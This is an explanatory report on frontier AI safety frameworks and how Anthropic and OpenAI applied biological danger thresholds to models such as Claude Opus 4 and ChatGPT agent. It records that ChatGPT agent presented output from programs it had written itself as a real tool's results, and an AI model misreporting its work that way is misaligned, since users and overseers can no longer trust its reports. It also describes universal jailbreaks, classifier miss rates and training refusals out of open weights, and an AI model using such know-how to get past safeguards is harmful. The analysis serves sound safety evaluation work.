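# How frontier AI developers responded when their models first neared their own danger thresholds

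## What are danger thresholds, and what was supposed to happen at them?

An AI developer sets danger thresholds for its own models. Each is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which also describe their planned tests and measures. Anthropic (2023) published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish similar documents. By December 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety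 Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Most thresholds concern a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or to automate AI research.

### A promise made in advance

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further training until they are. His main example is a model that can walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to stop determined users from extracting the advice. It would also have to make terrorists very unlikely to get the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse.

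Karnofsky thought in 2024 that even the best models probably could not do this, but he saw an advantage in promising early. People who expect the capability next year and people who never expect it can accept the same commitment, because the first group gets safeguards soon and the second has to do little more than test. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer that knows its trigger can plan and hire for it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) added the political argument that companies can adopt such policies quickly and so try out methods for later regulation.

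One weakness of this arrangement is that a developer makes the promise when it is easy to keep, but has to honour it when a finished model is ready for release. Much then depends on how clearly the developer defined the trigger and who interprets the tests.

### Capability and risk

The trigger in these frameworks is a capability, meaning something the model can do. A risk threshold would instead cap the harm that people are willing to accept, for instance as a probability per year. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives one such range, from 0.01% down to 0.00000001% per year. Nuclear engineers can estimate such probabilities from component failure rates, but AI developers have no comparable history. Their estimates are mostly qualitative, as the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association,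 acknowledges in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes developers as using capability as a stand-in for risk. The stand-in is imperfect because a very capable model behind strong safeguards may endanger fewer people than a weaker one whose weights have been stolen. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes judging first whether a model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards and, if so, whether the risk that remains with them is acceptable. METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its survey that there was no agreed way to decide what is acceptable.

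### From threat model to revision

To set a danger threshold, a developer first writes a threat model, usually after consulting outside specialists. The threat model describes who might do what harm with an AI system, by what route and with what consequences. The developer then derives the threshold from it. Google DeepMind looked for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause the harm, and called this a critical capability level (CCL). One of its 2024 CCLs described a model that could significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Another, defined without a number, described a model capable of "significantly enabling" a non-expert to develop known biological threats.

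Nobody can run the test that would settle the biology question, because it would require determined novices, some with the model and some without, to try to produce and release a real weapon. Karnofsky lists what developers can do instead: laboratory work with a harmless organism, exercises built from an expert's conversations with novices, and, most commonly, sets of questions much easier than the real task. If a model fails these easier tests even though the testers tried hard to get the best out of it, the developer can argue that it is far from the threshold, but if it passes, they have learned little about whether a novice would succeed. As models improve, developers can lose the argument that a model is safe before they have any proof that it is dangerous.

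Developers also need a safety margin, because a model can grow more capable between rounds of tests. Anthropic measured this margin in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to reach a given ability without any improvement in training methods. It promised tests after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer. If danger began at 60 units, the test would trigger at 10, and a model just below the trigger at one check would have at most about 40 units at the next, still well short of 60. Google DeepMind planned a sixfold interval and a sixfold buffer, so a model that just missed the trigger could have almost 60 units by the next test. Both calculations assume that the developer knows where the danger begins, which is uncertain.

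A determination is the developer's formal decision on whether a model has reached a threshold. It combines test results, an inference from those results to the real-world task, a rule about which side bears the burden of proof, and the authority of whoever signs it. The three original frameworks differ most on that authority.

| Framework | Name of the threshold | Who decides | What is due when a model reaches it |
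|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | AI Safety Level (ASL), with ASL-3 next in line | Anthropic named no single decider; its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the results | Tighter security before further training and stronger misuse protection before release; otherwise a pause |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | "High" and "critical" risk | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal group; the board may reverse the decision | Release only if safeguards bring the risk down to "medium"; further development only if they bring it down to "high" |
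| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Critical capability level (CCL) | Google DeepMind named nobody | A response plan, triggered by the early-warning tests; if safeguards are not ready, a hold or additional protocols such as more precise tests |

OpenAI gave the fullest account of how the decision is made. Its Preparedness team runs the tests, and a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the leadership makes a recommendation. The leadership may also decide without the group. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* confirms that the leadership kept the final decision when the company cut its levels to two, High and Critical, in April 2025. Models with High capability now require safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also require them during development.

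The three companies also differed in how firmly they tied a threshold to a consequence. Anthropic described two packages of measures in detail, one for the security of the weights and one for release. Karnofsky pointed out that Google DeepMind had left the match between CCLs and safeguards to case-by-case judgement. Under Anthropic's stricter procedure, if a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, and the model was not close to the danger, the company would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the next level's security measures were in place. This is sensible when early tests are crude, but it leaves the most consequential judgement in the procedure to the developer at the moment when a pause would hurt it most.

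The companies made weaker promises about publication. Anthropic promised to share test results after release "where possible". OpenAI promised to show the reports and decisions to its board and, with redactions, to its staff. It also promised that independent auditors would check the tests at intervals the advisory group would set, or when the leadership or the board asked. Google DeepMind was still considering whom to alert outside the company.

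All three companies told readers to expect revisions, and OpenAI called its levels "speculative". Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. OpenAI sent changes through the same process as its other decisions, and Google DeepMind promised periodic review. Each company has since rewritten its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated April 2026, is version 3.1.

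The developer controls every step, from the threat model to the revision. Outsiders advise and sometimes test or audit. Newer rules have changed this only in part, since companies still set their own thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passages that METR reproduces, requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

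### Uplift, and why a number does not settle the verdict

Thresholds for misuse are mostly based on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Because a person can attempt a task for the first time only once, testers compare two similar groups, one with the model and one without.

In a hypothetical trial, 20 of 100 novices with a search engine complete a laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a weapon. Among 100 similar novices who also have the model, 50 complete it. The uplift is 2.5 times (50 divided by 20), or 30 percentage points in absolute terms. Accounting only for chance, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.6 to 3.9. With ten people in each group and the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.6 to 10, so the trial could not show that the model helped at all.

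Anthropic's threshold, as METR recorded it in March 2025, was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The comparison was with the online resources available in 2023, for attackers with funding and up to a year. One reader of the invented trial could say that the model plainly assists significantly, because it more than doubles the success rate. Another could answer that the trial covered only one step. If a weapon takes four such steps, equally hard and independent, 0.16% of novices would complete them all without the model and 6.25% would with it. That is a 39-fold uplift, but more than nine in ten novices would still fail. Both readings are consistent with these figures and with the word "significantly".

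British government guidance, which Pistillo quotes, recommended thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. He reports the criticism that OpenAI's 2023 phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" doesn't meet this standard because observers could reasonably disagree about what it means.

The choice of baseline gives developers even more discretion. If a rival's model already lets 40 of 100 novices succeed, counting it in the baseline cuts the new model's uplift from 2.5 to 1.25. Four successive models, each improving on the last by a factor of 1.25, would raise novices' successes from 20 in 100 to about 49 without one large jump. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids it, but the Forum warns that a developer who keeps to one may fall behind less careful competitors. In 2023, Anthropic took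 the strict approach and excluded other companies' language models from the baseline. According to the Forum, Microsoft measures uplift over currently available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download.

Exact numbers remove some of this freedom. Anthropic set a threshold for autonomous replication that anyone could check. A model would reach it by passing half of a list of tasks, where a pass meant at least one success in ten attempts. But Anthropic described the five tasks on the list as placeholders that would almost certainly change substantially, so the threshold still depended on someone's judgement about which tasks to include. Microsoft, quoted by METR, argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still at an early stage. That was a fair reason for loose wording in 2023, but it is less convincing once a model is near a threshold,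 because loose wording also helps a company that would rather not be bound.

### What a developer can do at the line

A developer whose model approaches a threshold has more choices than yes and no, and it may combine several of them.

- It can declare the threshold met, accepting that the model has the capability, and apply the safeguards that it promised.
- It can make a precautionary declaration: it applies the safeguards because it cannot rule the capability out, and makes no claim that the model has it. Users meet the same protections either way, but the factual question stays open.
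- It can issue a rule-out, a determination that the model is clearly below the threshold. This needs tests hard enough for a failure to mean something.
- It can reword the threshold. A model that met the old text may fall short of the new one without having changed at all.
- It can drop the whole risk category, which removes the tests and the promised safeguards along with the threshold.
- It can loosen the response. The threshold keeps its wording, but reaching it now obliges the developer to do less.
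- It can say nothing, and release the model with no published determination. Outsiders then cannot distinguish a model that passed its checks from one that nobody checked.

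## Why did Anthropic activate ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. It had released all its earlier models under the ASL-2 baseline. The company said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its danger threshold for CBRN weapons, so it would apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution while it continued to evaluate the model. It called the decision provisional.

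### A decision that began before the tests

A model reaches that threshold if it can "significantly assist" would-be attackers who have only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below this level to stay at ASL-2. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on proxy tasks, which are safer substitutes for work on a biological weapon, and the company expected its next models to approach or cross the threshold.

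After that launch, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to put stronger protections on its next frontier model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice to get them right.

The tests of Opus 4 followed the procedure in Anthropic's RSP. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested several snapshots of the model, saved at different points in training. Some were "helpful-only" versions, without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The team included every snapshot's scores in its report so a strong result from an earlier version would count. A second internal team criticised the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and the chief executive then made the decision.

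### What the tests found

Most of the tests of Opus 4 were rule-out tests, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability if it does badly. Anthropic also describes rule-in tests, which would show that a model has the capability, but these are harder to run because they usually need human participants.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two Claude 4 models describes a controlled planning trial, the test that came closest to measuring whether Claude could help someone acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people, recruited through two outside contractors, had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring one. The control group had ordinary internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte staff graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

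The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 3.7's uplift under the same rubric had been 1.53 times. Every participant made at least one critical error, a mistake that would have made the plan fail.

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at an uplift of up to 2.8 times, and held that an uplift of five times would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the first cut-off, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to rule the threshold out. The arithmetic supports that conclusion. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's average, and Anthropic gave that average a margin of 13 points either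 way. If the margins are standard deviations among nine people per group, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If they are already 95% intervals for the averages, it runs from about 1.4 to 4.4.

No model could have reached the upper cut-off of five times the control group's score in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and five times that is 125%, more than full marks. Anthropic also gave an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which would have been unreachable too if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. On that reading, the trial could show that a model was below the threshold or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model was above the threshold.

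The other tests for the ASL-3 threshold gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules the threshold out; above 0.8 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
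| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Laboratory-skills questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three | Near human level on three |

The long virology tasks require a model to work through a multi-step process with software tools, and Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one of them. Even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on the questions with images, so those questions could not distinguish between the models. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, although Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. No model completed the whole task in a DNA design exercise.

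Expert red-teaming had no numerical cut-off. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience played the attacker, questioning the models for three days, and then judged whether releasing them without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully raise the risk. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, though it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers also reported that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

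Anthropic was more definite about the next level, ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and ruled it out. The expert who tested for ASL-4 over two days thought Opus 4 was about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7, and the model also scored below the threshold on most of the computational biology tasks. Critics disputed whether the company had kept its earlier promise about defining ASL-4.

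### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without the new protections. In the planning trial, it had added little to what Sonnet 3.7 could do. Deloitte's testers also found it clearly weaker than Opus 4 and similar to Sonnet 3.7, with improvements too small to increase the harm.

The virology scores are harder to reconcile with this decision. Under Anthropic's scheme, a model that scores between 0.5 and 0.8 needs additional evaluation, and Sonnet 4 scored in that range on both tasks. Anthropic correctly noted that the model remained below the rule-in mark, but the test rules the threshold out only when a model scores below 0.5. The planning trial is also incomplete evidence about the released model, because participants used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. If the published margins are 95% intervals, the upper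 end of Sonnet 4's uplift is about 3.0, above the 2.8 cut-off.

None of this makes the decision unreasonable, since the human trial's results agreed with the experts' views. Anthropic also planned further tests, although it did not expect them to change the result. But it treated the danger as ruled out for one model despite middle-zone scores, and as not ruled out for the other despite an uplift below the cut-off. In both cases, the people in charge weighed all the evidence and reached a judgement that the numbers alone would not have produced.

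### What ASL-3 added

The safeguards were meant to prevent misuse of the released model and theft of its weights. Anthropic believed that a novice would need detailed help over weeks or months to build a weapon, so its misuse measures focused on jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get past a model's refusals) that work reliably across a whole dangerous subject. Anthropic did not try to block every isolated fact about weapons.

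The central measure was a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's responses and block dangerous material in real time. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless requests. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. When Anthropic reran its biology-related test prompts with the ASL-3 protections in place, they blocked every response that had been harmful without them.

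Anthropic supplemented the classifiers with slower checks. More powerful monitoring systems were to examine conversations afterwards, contractors watched public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, and outside researchers could earn rewards for reporting them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists rewards of $1,500 to $26,000. Its *Risk Report* (2026) gives a maximum of $45,000 by February 2026, with more than 100 people taking part each month. By then, Anthropic had lowered the priority of the after-the-fact monitoring because it had not found the results useful enough to act on.

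Some customers have legitimate reasons to work with material that the classifiers block, so Anthropic vets organisations by hand and exempts those it accepts. In February 2026 one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Government users with security clearances could also use Claude without the classifiers on isolated secret networks, and Anthropic set no limit on how many could do so.

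To protect the weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Employees need a second person's approval to access the weights, and that access is temporary. Company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model's files are so large that copying them over a slow connection would give the security team time to notice a theft. The controls are meant to stop criminals, terrorists and ordinary corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic had changed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders eight days before the launch.

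Anthropic also had to interpret the RSP's call for safeguards that make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. It took this to mean placing significant obstacles in the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledged that others might read the phrase more strictly. It expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak for the whole subject to exist on at most one day in every five to ten. By its own estimate, ASL-3 would greatly reduce access to harmful help but not eliminate it.

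### What it cost

Anthropic called the extra computation needed to run the classifiers "moderate" but gave no figure. It gave no figure for false refusals either, saying that it had reduced them significantly and expected them only in a narrow range of traffic.

Anthropic's test of how quickly it could repair the classifiers gives some idea of the trade-off. Retraining them on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but it also raised wrongful blocking on a set of difficult, harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Ordinary users would see far less wrongful blocking, because most of their questions have nothing to do with advanced biology, but a biologist without an exemption might notice it.

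According to the system card, Opus 4 refused 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, down from 0.45% for Sonnet 3.7. These rates count the model's own refusals across a broad range of topics, so they don't measure how often the biology classifiers make errors.

The protections also required staff. In its standard, Anthropic expected that 5% to 10% of employees would have to work on security. At launch the share was 5.2%, including people in related roles.

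### What "cannot rule out" settles

If Anthropic had required proof of danger, it could have kept Opus 4 at ASL-2 until a test showed that the model had crossed the threshold. That might have taken a long time because, as Anthropic points out, the nearer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. The public would have had the less protected model while doubt was greatest. By requiring proof of safety instead, the company accepted some unnecessary computing costs and refusals in exchange for a lower chance of helping someone build a weapon. This seems the right choice, since helping someone build a weapon would be a much worse mistake than adding protections that weren't needed.

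Anthropic's account is less clear about how voluntary this was. Its launch announcement said the RSP requires the higher standard for any model that the company has "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below a threshold. It also described the early use of ASL-3 as something the policy allows, a way to err on the side of caution. Once the tests had failed to show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, the first rule applied and the safeguards were required. Anthropic went beyond that requirement by preparing them months before it had the results.

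That preparation also limits what we can learn about the policy from this case. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Billy Perrigo of TIME described the launch as the first real test of the RSP. The launch tested whether Anthropic would spend money on safeguards for a danger it had not proved, but not whether it would hold back a finished model, because the safeguards were ready. A harder case would be a model that fails its rule-out tests while the safeguards are still unfinished.

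Even when a developer applies the standard in good faith, it has a weakness: nobody ever has to decide whether the model has passed the threshold. Anthropic kept the right to remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not. That is fair in principle, since a precaution should end when the reason for it does. But the announcement set no date for a conclusion and specified no result that would lead to one, and Anthropic itself would be the judge. Governments, rival companies and sceptics therefore could not treat the declaration as a finding either way on whether AI now helps novices to build weapons.

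### The question Anthropic left open

Anthropic had more evidence about planning than its competitors at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, lists such a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Planning is only part of making a weapon, though. Within weeks of the launch, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether tests like these capture the risk of an amateur developing one.

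The largest gap in the evidence concerns laboratory work. Much practical biology depends on tacit knowledge, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready, and a written plan does not show whether a novice has it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) reports a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which suggests that tacit knowledge may be a lower barrier than many experts assume. The pilot was too small and its procedures too simple to settle either point, and Anthropic was helping to fund a larger laboratory trial.

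In that September article, the company still called Opus 4's protections precautionary. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "significant uncertainty" about the risk that Opus 4 and its more advanced models actually posed. Its reasons were much the same as at launch. It did not know how skilled real attackers would be, experts disagreed about tacit knowledge, and it could test only proxies for the dangerous work. By then, nine months after the release, it had neither declared the threshold met nor returned to ASL-2 for models of this strength.

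Since launching Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for any model with similar or greater general capabilities, which it checks by comparing scores on automated tests. It reserves expensive human trials for models below the frontier, where the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3 is still in doubt. In its February 2026 summary of the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, the company reused the 2.53 figure from the Opus 4 trial because it had not run a new one. This approach saves money and errs towards protection, but it gives Anthropic little reason to fund research that might show whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

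## How did OpenAI come to treat its models as High in biology?

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web, runs code and works through long tasks for its user. Like Anthropic, OpenAI took precautions. It treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry and applied the safeguards for that level, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it.

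Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it "can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" here means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

### From Low to "on the cusp"

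In 2024, OpenAI still graded risk on four levels from Low to Critical. It rated GPT-4o Low for CBRN weapons. In September, it gave a Medium rating to o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reported that OpenAI had found the o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered the danger limited because such experts already know a lot, and it believed that non-experts could not use the models to create a threat. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a blog post published soon after the launch, objected that testing whether a model helps trained experts does not show whether it can help novices.

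The next reasoning model, o3-mini, also received a Medium for CBRN, according to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, which was still low enough for release.

In February 2025, OpenAI gave the same rating to deep research, a tool built on an early version of o3 that searches the web and writes reports. But the *Deep research system card* warned that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that the company expected them to reach that point soon. The test results were mixed. Without its safety training, deep research answered 62% of a set of virology questions correctly, against a human average of 40%. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the best version scored only 28%, while the median expert scored 42%.

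OpenAI repeated the warning almost word for word in April, when it released o3 and o4-mini under its rewritten framework. Its Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached High. One version of o3, with web access and no safety training, scored 43% on the laboratory questions, slightly above the median expert, but OpenAI later lowered that score after further work to remove answers the model could have found online. By then the company was using a monitor that could block dangerous biology answers. When OpenAI tested it on 309 conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe, it missed four.

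### The June warning

On 18 June, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It gave no date, but Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected some of o3's successors to get there. He was more worried about novices copying known threats than about entirely new threats. He said that neither 99% nor one failure in 100,000 would be good enough for systems that detect misuse, because "we basically need, like, near perfection".

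OpenAI had already put early versions of the planned safeguards on o3 and other models that it considered below High, and its board's safety committee had reviewed the approach. Like Anthropic, OpenAI prepared for a threshold before deciding that any model had met it, which made the later decision easier.

### The decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) bases the decision on accumulated small improvements. Earlier models had been close to the High threshold, the new one was somewhat better, and a series of improvements that each look minor can together take a model past the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle risk creep, at least within one company's own series of models.

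The Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the release as High and later found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's leadership was responsible for the final decision, with oversight from the board's safety committee. The company did not name the person who made that decision.

The company ran four sets of written tests.

| Test | Design | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Answers on the five stages of creating a biological threat, with another AI model as grader | None given | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with web access |
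| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions on laboratory problems, some relying on images | Average 40% | Above the average, but no better than earlier models |
| Laboratory procedures | 108 open-ended questions on how to fix a faulty procedure | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Best of the models, but below both |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things people normally learn only in the field | 80th-percentile PhD 63%, expert consensus 80% | Above 63%, but not above 80% |

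These results are very unlikely to have decided the matter, because even GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, beat the human average in virology. The framework also calls for "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a given level, but OpenAI published none for these tests, only human scores for comparison.

The outside assessments were more informative. Eight people from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks but better where it could gather and combine many sources. On ten very hard questions, chosen because o3 usually failed them and a thorough literature search would help, the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. The agent also partly completed an exercise in obtaining a pathogen by evading an established control, and got past an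 error that had stopped earlier models. Two of SecureBio's virologists concluded that the agent could combine background, experimental design and practical help in one exchange, which made the path to harm clearer.

SecureBio also found weaknesses. When the agent could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results. The agent scored below o3 on two further tests, but those scores may understate its ability because its behaviour had apparently changed during testing and it was answering after about fifteen seconds of reasoning.

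Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the model. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought its knowledge approached that of a specialist, though it was less reliable at carrying out tasks with tools. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The High threshold concerns people with only a basic background, but the strongest evidence was about people with somewhat more. This fits OpenAI's conclusion that it had good reason to doubt the model was safely below High but had not shown that it was above.

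Signature Science, a national security contractor, tested for the Critical level by assessing whether the model could help design new biological weapons. The model could summarise the published literature well, but the experts found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

### The safeguards that followed

Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would need help for weeks or months and so concentrated on blocking universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole subject. It used several layers of safeguards.

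- It trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers on biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses.
- A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic for biology. A second, reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer.
- Automated systems and human reviewers look for suspicious accounts. OpenAI can ban the users and, in extreme cases, notify the police.
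- A repair team collects jailbreaks from social media, production traffic and a reward programme for outside researchers, then patches them.
- OpenAI planned to give vetted institutions a less restricted version, which would still refuse to help with weapons.
- To protect the weights, it relies on access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring.

The second-stage monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult test set, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. That is far from Heidecke's standard of near perfection. But the set included attacks that had beaten an earlier version, and an attacker also has to get past the model's own refusals and avoid a ban.

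Outside testers found gaps in the defences before the launch. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had access to confidential details of the defences, identified seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure. It still considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

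OpenAI also ran a trial with people who had scientific training outside biology. The participants answered questions about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin, once with ordinary internet resources and once with the agent as well.

| Topic | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

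OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect. The trial supports this but does not rule out a smaller effect. The published margins imply a change of between about −3 and +15 percentage points for abrin, and between −13 and +11 for anthrax. More importantly, participants used the product with its safeguards on, so the trial tested the protections and cannot show that the underlying model was below High. Anthropic's planning trial, by contrast, had measured what Claude could do without safeguards.

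### Reactions, and the models that came next

Nikki Teran, a consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. Her *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* leaves three practical questions open: how well the protections would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers, and how fast it could detect and stop an attacker.

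The press had trouble conveying that the classification was a precaution, not a finding. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, told Fortune's readers that the classification meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance. The same article quotes Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, who said the company could not be sure of that, but that he thought the risk was "very real" and that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been deeply irresponsible.

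In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High on the same grounds, again saying in the *GPT-5* system card that it lacked definitive evidence. It continued to treat later flagship models as High, including GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

### Why the open-weight models were not High

On 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models whose weights anyone can download. It determined that they did not reach High. A High determination would have made the release very hard to justify, because most of the safeguards described above work only while OpenAI runs the model. Once people have the weights, OpenAI cannot block the model's answers, ban users or patch a weakness, and users can train the refusals away.

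Under the framework, testers should consider fine-tuning (further training) when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe doing this with gpt-oss. They acted as a capable attacker and trained the model, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at tasks related to biological threats. The resulting model still did worse than o3. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to an attacker, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

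Outside reviewers of the method, including METR and SecureBio, made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. It declined others, such as giving the model many attempts at every test and keeping the best, which might have revealed more ability. Reviewers also wanted to drop the test on laboratory procedures because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it as a useful extra signal.

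The two verdicts are consistent because both rest on a comparison with o3. ChatGPT agent was somewhat better than o3, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was worse. But OpenAI had described o3 itself as on the cusp, so a model can score below o3 and still be close to the High threshold. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason to want a wider margin for an open model than for one that OpenAI can withdraw. The comparison with other open models does not show that gpt-oss had such a margin, because it concerns how much risk the release would add, while the High threshold concerns what a model can do compared with the tools of 2021.

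### The same doubt under different rules

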